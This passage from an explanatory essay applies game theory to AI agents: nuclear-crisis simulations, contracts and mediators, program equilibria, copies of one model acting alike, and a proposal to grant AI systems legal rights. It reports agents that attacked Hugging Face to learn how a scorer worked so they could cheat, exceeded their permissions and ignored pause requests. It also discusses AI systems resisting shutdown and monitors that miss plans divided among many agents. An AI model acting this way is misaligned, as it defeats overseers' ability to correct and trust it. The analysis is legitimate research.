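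The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. Payne concludes in the abstract that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73% includes opponents who held their position. To judge whether the threats had any effect, we would also need to know how often opponents backed down when nobody had threatened them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to back them up, while Claude made 34 and was more likely to act. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's, so Claude's better record of following through didn't produce noticeably more compliance on the next turn.

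In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one aimed at a military target. Opponents backed down afterwards in only 14% or 18% of cases, depending on which of Payne's two counts we use. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. It was usually restrained in its four open-ended games against other models and lost them all, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of these, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", and launched a nuclear strike. We would expect this from backward induction, because nobody can retaliate after the last turn, so threats of retaliation no longer deter a strike. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which Payne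 acknowledges may explain some of the change.

### Why the simulation is weak evidence about real crises

The rules rewarded escalation. The more aggressive side gained territory, territory decided the winner, and deaths didn't count against either side. A threat to destroy cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. *AI goes nuclear* (2026) reports that a senior researcher at the RAND Corporation questioned whether the design itself encouraged escalation.

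More fundamentally, the game's design limits what we can learn from it about threats. Payne describes the contest over territory as one in which each side's gain is the other's loss. A threat works in chicken because both players want to avoid the crash, but a zero-sum game has no outcome that both want to avoid. The models also couldn't bind themselves to anything, and neither saw the other's signal until the following turn. So it isn't surprising that so few threats worked. But the prompts warned of catastrophe, and GPT-5.2 often tried to spare civilians, so the models may have had goals besides the score.

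The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a warning, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only escalate the conflict. Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

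Headlines about the study are easy to misread because it reports 95% for more than one thing. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the figure refers to threats, but Payne gives the same percentage for games with actual nuclear use. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models use battlefield nuclear weapons "routinely", but according to the LessWrong critique, even the most aggressive model chose nuclear use or something more severe in at most 11% of its actions. They can both be right, because Payne is counting games and the critique is counting individual actions.

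Payne's best reply is that the rules don't explain the differences between models. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, neither side went beyond nuclear warnings in 40 turns, while Claude and Gemini quickly escalated in the same scenario. But 21 games are too few to measure these differences well, no people played for comparison, and newer models have replaced all three. Keay adds in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that real crises don't follow scripts and that overconfidence in simple models of war has often led to disaster. Still, the study shows that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of restraint in another, particularly when the model is about to lose.

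### Contracts and mediators

Two players who can't trust each other's promises may still agree on new rules. The agents on the shared line, for example, each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract that requires anyone who defects to pay the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
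|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever B does, so cooperation is dominant. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation dominant. Unlike a fine, the payment goes from one player to the other, and if both cooperate, nobody pays anything.

Both players have to agree to the deal. If A alone promises to pay B 1.5 for cooperating, B cooperates and A defects, so each gets 1.5 instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof that the players won't both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if each promises payments separately. The contracts they study take effect only once every player has accepted.

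Another solution, which needs no payments, is a mediator that each agent can let choose for it. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating without delegating. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best response. So A never does worse by delegating. A mediator that only gave advice would fail, because an agent advised to cooperate would do better by defecting.

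### CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues compared four arrangements that might sustain cooperation: repetition with the same partner, reputation, mediation and contracts. With reputation, players change partners every round but can see how each new partner has behaved. They tested one version that showed only the partner's own record and another that also showed the records of the partner's past partners.

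They prove that all four can work in theory. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, a mediator or a contract can let players reach the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too, if another round is likely enough. All the proofs use a version of grim trigger, in which the players fall back on the original equilibrium if anyone fails to do their part. The contract lets each player who does its part collect a large sum from every other player, and these sums cancel out if all do their part.

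The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't rule out worse results. If every agent expects the others to reject any contract and defect, doing the same is still an equilibrium.

Tewolde and colleagues then tested language models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, the trust game, the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. The traveller's dilemma is the pricing game between two sellers that Kundu and colleagues also used. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 into a common pot, which grows by half before they split it equally. Each player ends up with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do, but a player gets back only 0.5 of the 1 it contributes.

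The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning before answering. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and matched it against itself and all the others. With mediation and contracts, the models proposed and voted on the terms themselves. With repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and the models could see the last three rounds.

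Without any of these arrangements, the models defected almost every time, except for GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most games. The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulation in which models with better scores gradually replaced the others. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

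| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After better scorers spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The last column is encouraging because it suggests that competition can favour cooperative agents under the right rules. Without such rules, the same competition removed the little cooperation there was. But the simulation only changed how common each model was and didn't let any of them learn. A developer training an agent to exploit these arrangements might find weaknesses that none of the six models found.

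### Why the results differed

The averages hide large differences between games. Repetition achieved 89% of the possible gain in the trust game but only 33% in the public goods game, where one free rider among three players can discourage the others. Contracts were more consistent, achieving between 71% and 88% in every game.

The main reason is probably how much each player has to guess about the others. Under a good contract, cooperation is the best choice whatever the others do. With repetition, cooperation is best only if the partner will reward it, so an agent has to predict the partner's strategy. With reputation, the agent has to predict how a series of strangers will interpret its record. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58% of the models' written reasoning about reputation.

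Reputation also requires agents to distinguish a defection that punishes a cheat from one without cause, and a simple record doesn't show what the other agent had done. The fuller records do, yet the models did worse with them, perhaps because long histories confused them. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Under reputation, they also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. So the models weren't calculating the value of a good reputation in the way the proof assumes.

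Contracts and mediation can work even if only one model can design good rules, as long as the others can recognise them. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator, which explains most of the gap between mediation and contracts. That gap disappeared once higher-scoring models took over the population.

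Side payments in a contract can make one party worse off even when the group does well. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, though results varied widely between runs. Contracts also helped much less in the stories that Cobben and colleagues used, where the contract bound only the other player.

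### Who enforces the agreement

In CoopEval, the software transferred the points automatically. Real agents would need an enforcer to do this, such as a court or a platform that holds deposits. The enforcer also has to detect defections. As in the inspection game, a heavier penalty can make up for weaker monitoring. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a payment of 1.5 deters defection only if the enforcer catches more than two thirds of defections. A payment of 5 works if it catches more than one in five, but a mistaken accusation then does more damage. Agents with little money of their own couldn't make such a payment, so their owners would have to be liable.

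The method also assumes that one player's loss can be the other's gain. Tewolde and colleagues note that this may be false for something like a keepsake, which is worth more to its owner than to anyone else. They also warn about collusion. In the traveller's dilemma, a successful contract keeps both sellers at the top price of $5. Courts can refuse to enforce a price-fixing agreement between people, but two agents might not need a court if they could lock deposits in software that pays out automatically.

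### Bargains between people and AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose using contracts to prevent a war between humans and AI. They consider future AI systems that are at least as capable as people, can carry out long-term plans and have goals that people don't share. A company that owns such a system would want to switch it off or reprogram it, and the system would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein argue that under current law the two sides would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do best to disable the other first.

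Threatening the system with punishment wouldn't help much. A threat works only if complying brings better treatment, and a system that expects to be shut down anyway has little more to lose. If humans instead gave AI systems a right not to be shut down, they couldn't credibly promise to respect it as the systems became more powerful, and the right would help one side only at the other's expense.

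The two sides also couldn't rely on a peace treaty, because after a successful attack the losing side would no longer be able to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. People could then trade computing power for a cancer cure, for example, in a deal small enough for a court to enforce. Many such deals would give both sides a growing reason to keep the peace, since a war would end the trade.

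We can illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, treating cooperation as peace and defection as attack. Suppose peace also allows trade worth 2 to each side, so mutual peace is worth 4 instead of 2. Staying peaceful is now the best response to a peaceful opponent, since a surprise attack is worth only 3. But attacking is still the best response to an attacker, so trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade were worth 5, a 20% chance would be enough.

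Some commentators object that people will eventually have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may stay better at some tasks, and that trade can benefit both sides even if they don't. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or 10 inspections in an hour, and a person can produce one of either. The system gives up 10 designs for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only one, so both gain if the system trades five designs for each of the person's inspections. Economists call this principle comparative advantage. It implies that some trade would be worthwhile, but the gains might not be large enough to prevent a war. The argument also depends on the person being there to trade with. A system might gain more by taking the person's land and energy to run more copies of itself than by trading.

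The proposal also depends on AI systems wanting what people offer. A promise of computing power might have little effect on models like those in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, whose stated preferences didn't improve their work. Salib and Goldstein are concerned with future systems that pursue goals more persistently, but those systems would also be the hardest for a court to control.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are not a complete solution and that conflict could still arise in many ways. One danger is that property would make AI systems more powerful. In the example, trade worth 2 makes peace worth 4, compared with 3 for a surprise attack. If the system's growing power raised the value of a surprise attack to 5, attacking would again be its dominant strategy, no matter how much both sides had already gained from trade. Peace would last only if the value of future trade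 grew at least as fast as the value of winning a war.

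## What changes when the players are copies or can read each other's code?

The contracts and mediators in CoopEval worked because the researchers' software enforced them. Two AI agents that can read each other's code may sometimes not need an enforcer, because each can work out what the other will do. Agents that can't read each other's code may still know something useful about each other, such as that they are copies of the same model.

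Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, set out a research agenda on players of this kind. They differ from people in four main ways:

- Anyone who has a program can copy it, so an agent that bargains for one person may face a copy that bargains for another.
- One agent can run a simulation of another before dealing with it.
- An agent may be able to inspect the code that determines another agent's choice.
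- An owner can wipe an agent's memory, so the agent may face the same choice repeatedly without knowing it.

Simulation alone can make an agent trustworthy. Suppose player 1 can send player 2 $10, which becomes $30 on the way, and player 2 can then return $15 or keep everything. If they play once, player 2 has no reason to return anything. But suppose player 1 sometimes simulates player 2 first, and sends nothing if the simulated player keeps the money. Player 2 can't tell whether it is being simulated, so it has to act the same way in both cases. If it returns $15, it ends up with $15. If it keeps everything, it gets $30 when player 1 hasn't simulated it and nothing when player 1 has. Returning the money is therefore better if player 1 runs the simulation more than half the time.

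Philosophers disagree about what player 2 should believe when the money arrives. If player 1 checks exactly half the time, player 2 could put the probability that there was no check at one half. Player 2 could also put it at one third, because player 2 runs twice in a game with a check and only once in a game without one. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, either answer can lead to good decisions if the agent combines it with a suitable theory of how to choose, and the two main theories also disagree about what to do against a copy.

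### The dilemma against a near-copy

Suppose the two agents on the shared line are near-copies, so that whatever A does, B makes the same choice with probability r. A's expected payoff is 2r if it cooperates and r + 3(1 − r), or 3 − 2r, if it defects. The two are equal at r = 0.75, and cooperating is better above that. At r = 0.9, for example, A expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting.

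An agent that reasons this way follows evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's own choice as evidence about everything else, including what its copy will do. Causal decision theory counts only the choice's effects. B runs on another machine and A can't affect B's choice, so defecting is still A's dominant strategy under this theory, even if r is 1.

Defenders of the causal view compare cooperating here to skipping a medical test because people who take it are more often ill. Skipping the test would be evidence of good health, but it wouldn't make anyone healthier. Defenders of the evidential view reply that two copies who reason evidentially get 2 each, while two who reason causally get 1 each. The causal side can answer that those who got 2 were lucky that their partners cooperated, and that each would have got 3 by defecting. That is true of each agent taken alone, but exact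 copies always make the same choice, so neither ever gets 3. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out the conflict between the two theories in 1969, and philosophers still haven't settled it.

A developer who decides how both copies will reason doesn't have to settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. Her decision causes both choices, so on either theory she should make the copies cooperate with each other. The dispute does matter when the agents come from different developers and are only similar, or when she trains an agent without choosing how it reasons. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which one common learning method produced agents that behaved more as causal theory recommends, while other methods led to evidential behaviour.

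Language models reason in both ways. The models that Kundu and colleagues tested nearly always defected in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but many cooperated when told that the other player was similar to them. As the stated similarity rose, the evidential share of their written reasoning rose too, to as much as 96%. They rarely mentioned the other player's welfare, so they seem to have cooperated because they expected to earn more. Some models, including GPT models, tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100% similarity.

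The researchers note that a similarity score doesn't specify what the other player does when it doesn't match, which can change whether an agent should cooperate. If "60% similar" means that the two players make the same choice 60% of the time, r is 0.6 and an evidential agent should defect. But it could mean that the other player's choice mirrors this agent's 60% of the time and is independent otherwise. Cooperating then gains 1 in the mirrored cases and loses 1 in the rest, so it is better than defecting by 0.2 on average.

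### Programs that read each other

Suppose two people, Alice and Bob, each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004 and called their equilibria program equilibria. In the simplest cooperative one, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

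If Alice and Bob both submit this program, each gets 2. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even when the game is played once and without outside enforcement. The dispute between the two decision theories doesn't arise here, because the program Alice submits affects what Bob's program does.

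But the rule is fragile, because an extra space in one program would make both defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds that would both rather fight global warming together than each clean up its own town. If AI systems managed the funds, their code would probably differ because the funds have different causes.

One repair is a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a suitable formal system can prove, for some statement, "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then by the theorem it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate,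 which makes the statement true. The system can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the formal system proves only true statements about the programs. It also doesn't need the other program to be a copy. But searching for proofs can take a very long time, and nobody knows how to prove such things about a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of the other player's code. This is more practical, but a model can misjudge a program, and an opponent could write code to mislead the model.

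Another fix uses simulation. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a probability of 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Without the 1% chance, two such programs would never finish, since each would have to run the other first. With that chance included, each simulation may still start another, but every step has a 1% chance of ending the chain with cooperation, and each program in the chain then copies that choice. Both players cooperate after running an average of 100 programs each.

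A player who submitted a program that always defects would get 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02 instead of 2. Raising the stopping probability to 25% would cut the average to four programs, but the player who always defects would then get 1.5. Above 50%, that player would get more than 2 and so do better by defecting.

These programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* notes that program games have their own folk theorem, so a single game can support as wide a range of outcomes as a repeated one. For example, Bob could submit a program that cooperates two times in three if Alice's program always cooperates, and defects otherwise. Alice's best response is to always cooperate, which gets her 1.33 on average instead of 1. But if she submits the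 same kind of program as Bob, neither program's condition is met and both defect.

Players who can read each other's code can also have more reason to make threats, since a commitment works only if the other player can see it. But Clifton (2020) points out in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that players who watch each other closely are less likely to make the same dangerous commitment at the same time.

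Clifton also describes using simulation to avoid a fight. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning a war over territory worth 10, and the war would cost each 3. Each expects 2 from fighting. If they instead let a trusted simulator pick the winner, each expects 5. The loser would still have to accept the result, which might be easier to ensure if each side could read the code that decides whether the other accepts.

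### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Predicting how a program will treat a partner that always cooperates is easier than predicting what it will do after it reads your code, which a program equilibrium requires.

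They then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. A match had ten stages. In each stage, both agents submitted a program, and the two programs read each other's code and played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each agent could study the one its opponent had just used. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

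The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple versions of tit-for-tat, and their programs used the opponent's code less after the first stage. Tit-for-tat works without reading any code if a game has enough rounds, so the cooperation in this experiment may have come more from repetition than from transparency.

The researchers also simulated a population in which higher-scoring types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid and lose points when the other player takes coins of their colour, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over. So transparency doesn't reliably favour cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld also report that standard learning algorithms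 have tended to end up at mutual defection in program games.

All of this assumes that the code a player reads is the code that runs. If an agent could show one program and run another, the code it showed would be cheap talk.

### When copies all do the same thing

Copies often act alike without reasoning about being copies. Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their model, their context and the software around the model. In a writing workshop, several agents gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

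Being alike is not enough to make copies cooperate. The agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma were similar in the way the evidential argument requires, yet they all defected at once. If each had reasoned that the others would choose as it did, it would have had reason to cooperate, since all of them would have done better that way.

In another experiment, Anthropic's agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. Suppose such a system can accept ten jobs a second and 100 agents each send one request every ten seconds, so all the requests succeed. An agent that starts sending 30 requests a second takes about three quarters of the places, but if all 100 agents do so, each can at best get its old share back. In the experiment, the agents had no other way to coordinate, and they set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million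 requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

The flooded queue is weaker evidence of conformity than the identical titles, because agents of different designs each had a reason to flood it and might have done so too. But similar agents are more likely to start at the same moment. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules. Copies could also use a rule that leads them to act differently, such as each waiting a random number of seconds.

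Similarity also weakens supervision. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of jobs. If a monitor independently misses 5% of those mistakes, one job in 400 has a mistake that goes undetected. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and misses exactly the mistakes it would make itself, the rate rises to one job in 20. Anderson therefore recommends that the monitor always be a different model, ideally from a different family. He also thinks developers underestimate the risk that many copies will go wrong together, even if none of them pursues a harmful goal in other situations.

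### Agents that gave up their own task

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be working alone attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and some of their tasks were impossible by mistake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's software scored answers so that they could cheat.

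Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little computing budget left and urged them to volunteer. One agent with a large budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its own test, and an experiment would reduce that to zero but raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. An agent that cares only about its own result should refuse, because it would lose its 5% chance and gain nothing. An agent that cares equally about every result should volunteer, because the others would gain two passes on average and it would lose only 0.05.

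The sacrifices are weaker evidence of concern for the group than they seem, because several of the volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. An agent with no chance of passing has nothing to lose, so its choice doesn't show how much it cares about the others. Another agent, which still thought it would pass, removed a risky experiment minutes before submitting its answer. Agents also regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, which is better evidence of concern for the group. METR noticed very few explicit trades and no agents trying to leave the shared work to others, which we would expect selfish players to do in a public goods game.

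i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses for this behaviour from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Training may have made the agents agreeable and therefore easy to pressure, they may have learned self-sacrifice from human writing, or training in groups may have rewarded them for shared success. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports part of the third hypothesis, attributing the unauthorised communication to training in which agents were meant to work together, which then affected how they behaved when they were meant to work alone.

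Some agents also seem to have simply obeyed. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it recognised it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and resumed. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 showed a wish to help peers or the group. METR didn't check these results in detail, but they suggest that most agents had a selfish reason to join, perhaps along with other reasons. That selfish reason rested on a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how the agents had found their answers. Many already had the right answer but kept trying to get round this check. OpenAI's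 version of the test had no such check, so an analyst who used its real payoffs would have predicted that the agents would submit their answers and stop.

### Agent, model or group?

When the agents are copies, the player could be the single agent, the model they all run on, or the group.

In Anthropic's experiment, three copies of one model fought over a program. Treating each copy as a separate player works best here, because an analyst who treated the model as a single player would have to explain why it was sabotaging itself.

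The model is a better unit for predicting shared mistakes. Suppose 1,000 copies face the same situation, and each has a 1% chance of doing something harmful. If the copies choose independently, about ten of them will do harm. If they always choose alike, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The expected number is ten in both cases, but a company that could handle ten failures might not survive 1,000.

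The message board is the best case for treating a group as the player. Its members divided the work, assigned tasks and vetoed one another's plans. But OpenAI says the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", since some agents ignored requests to pause and interfered with others' work. Anderson says that contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or that the group may have been an agent in its own right, with worse goals than its members.

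To tell whether the player is the group rather than each agent, we could look for choices that the group's payoffs predict and the members' payoffs don't. One example would be a sacrifice by an agent that had a good chance of passing, although an agent that cared about its peers might also make that sacrifice. In the clearest cases in METR's report, the agents thought they had little to lose, so these cases don't show that we need a group player to explain them. It is simpler to treat each agent as a player whose choices resemble the other agents' choices and whose payoff may include the other agents' success.

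Even if a group of agents isn't itself a player, an operator still has to watch it. Agents that would each accept correction when acting alone may not accept it when acting together, and a monitor that reads one agent's record at a time could miss a plan divided among hundreds of agents.
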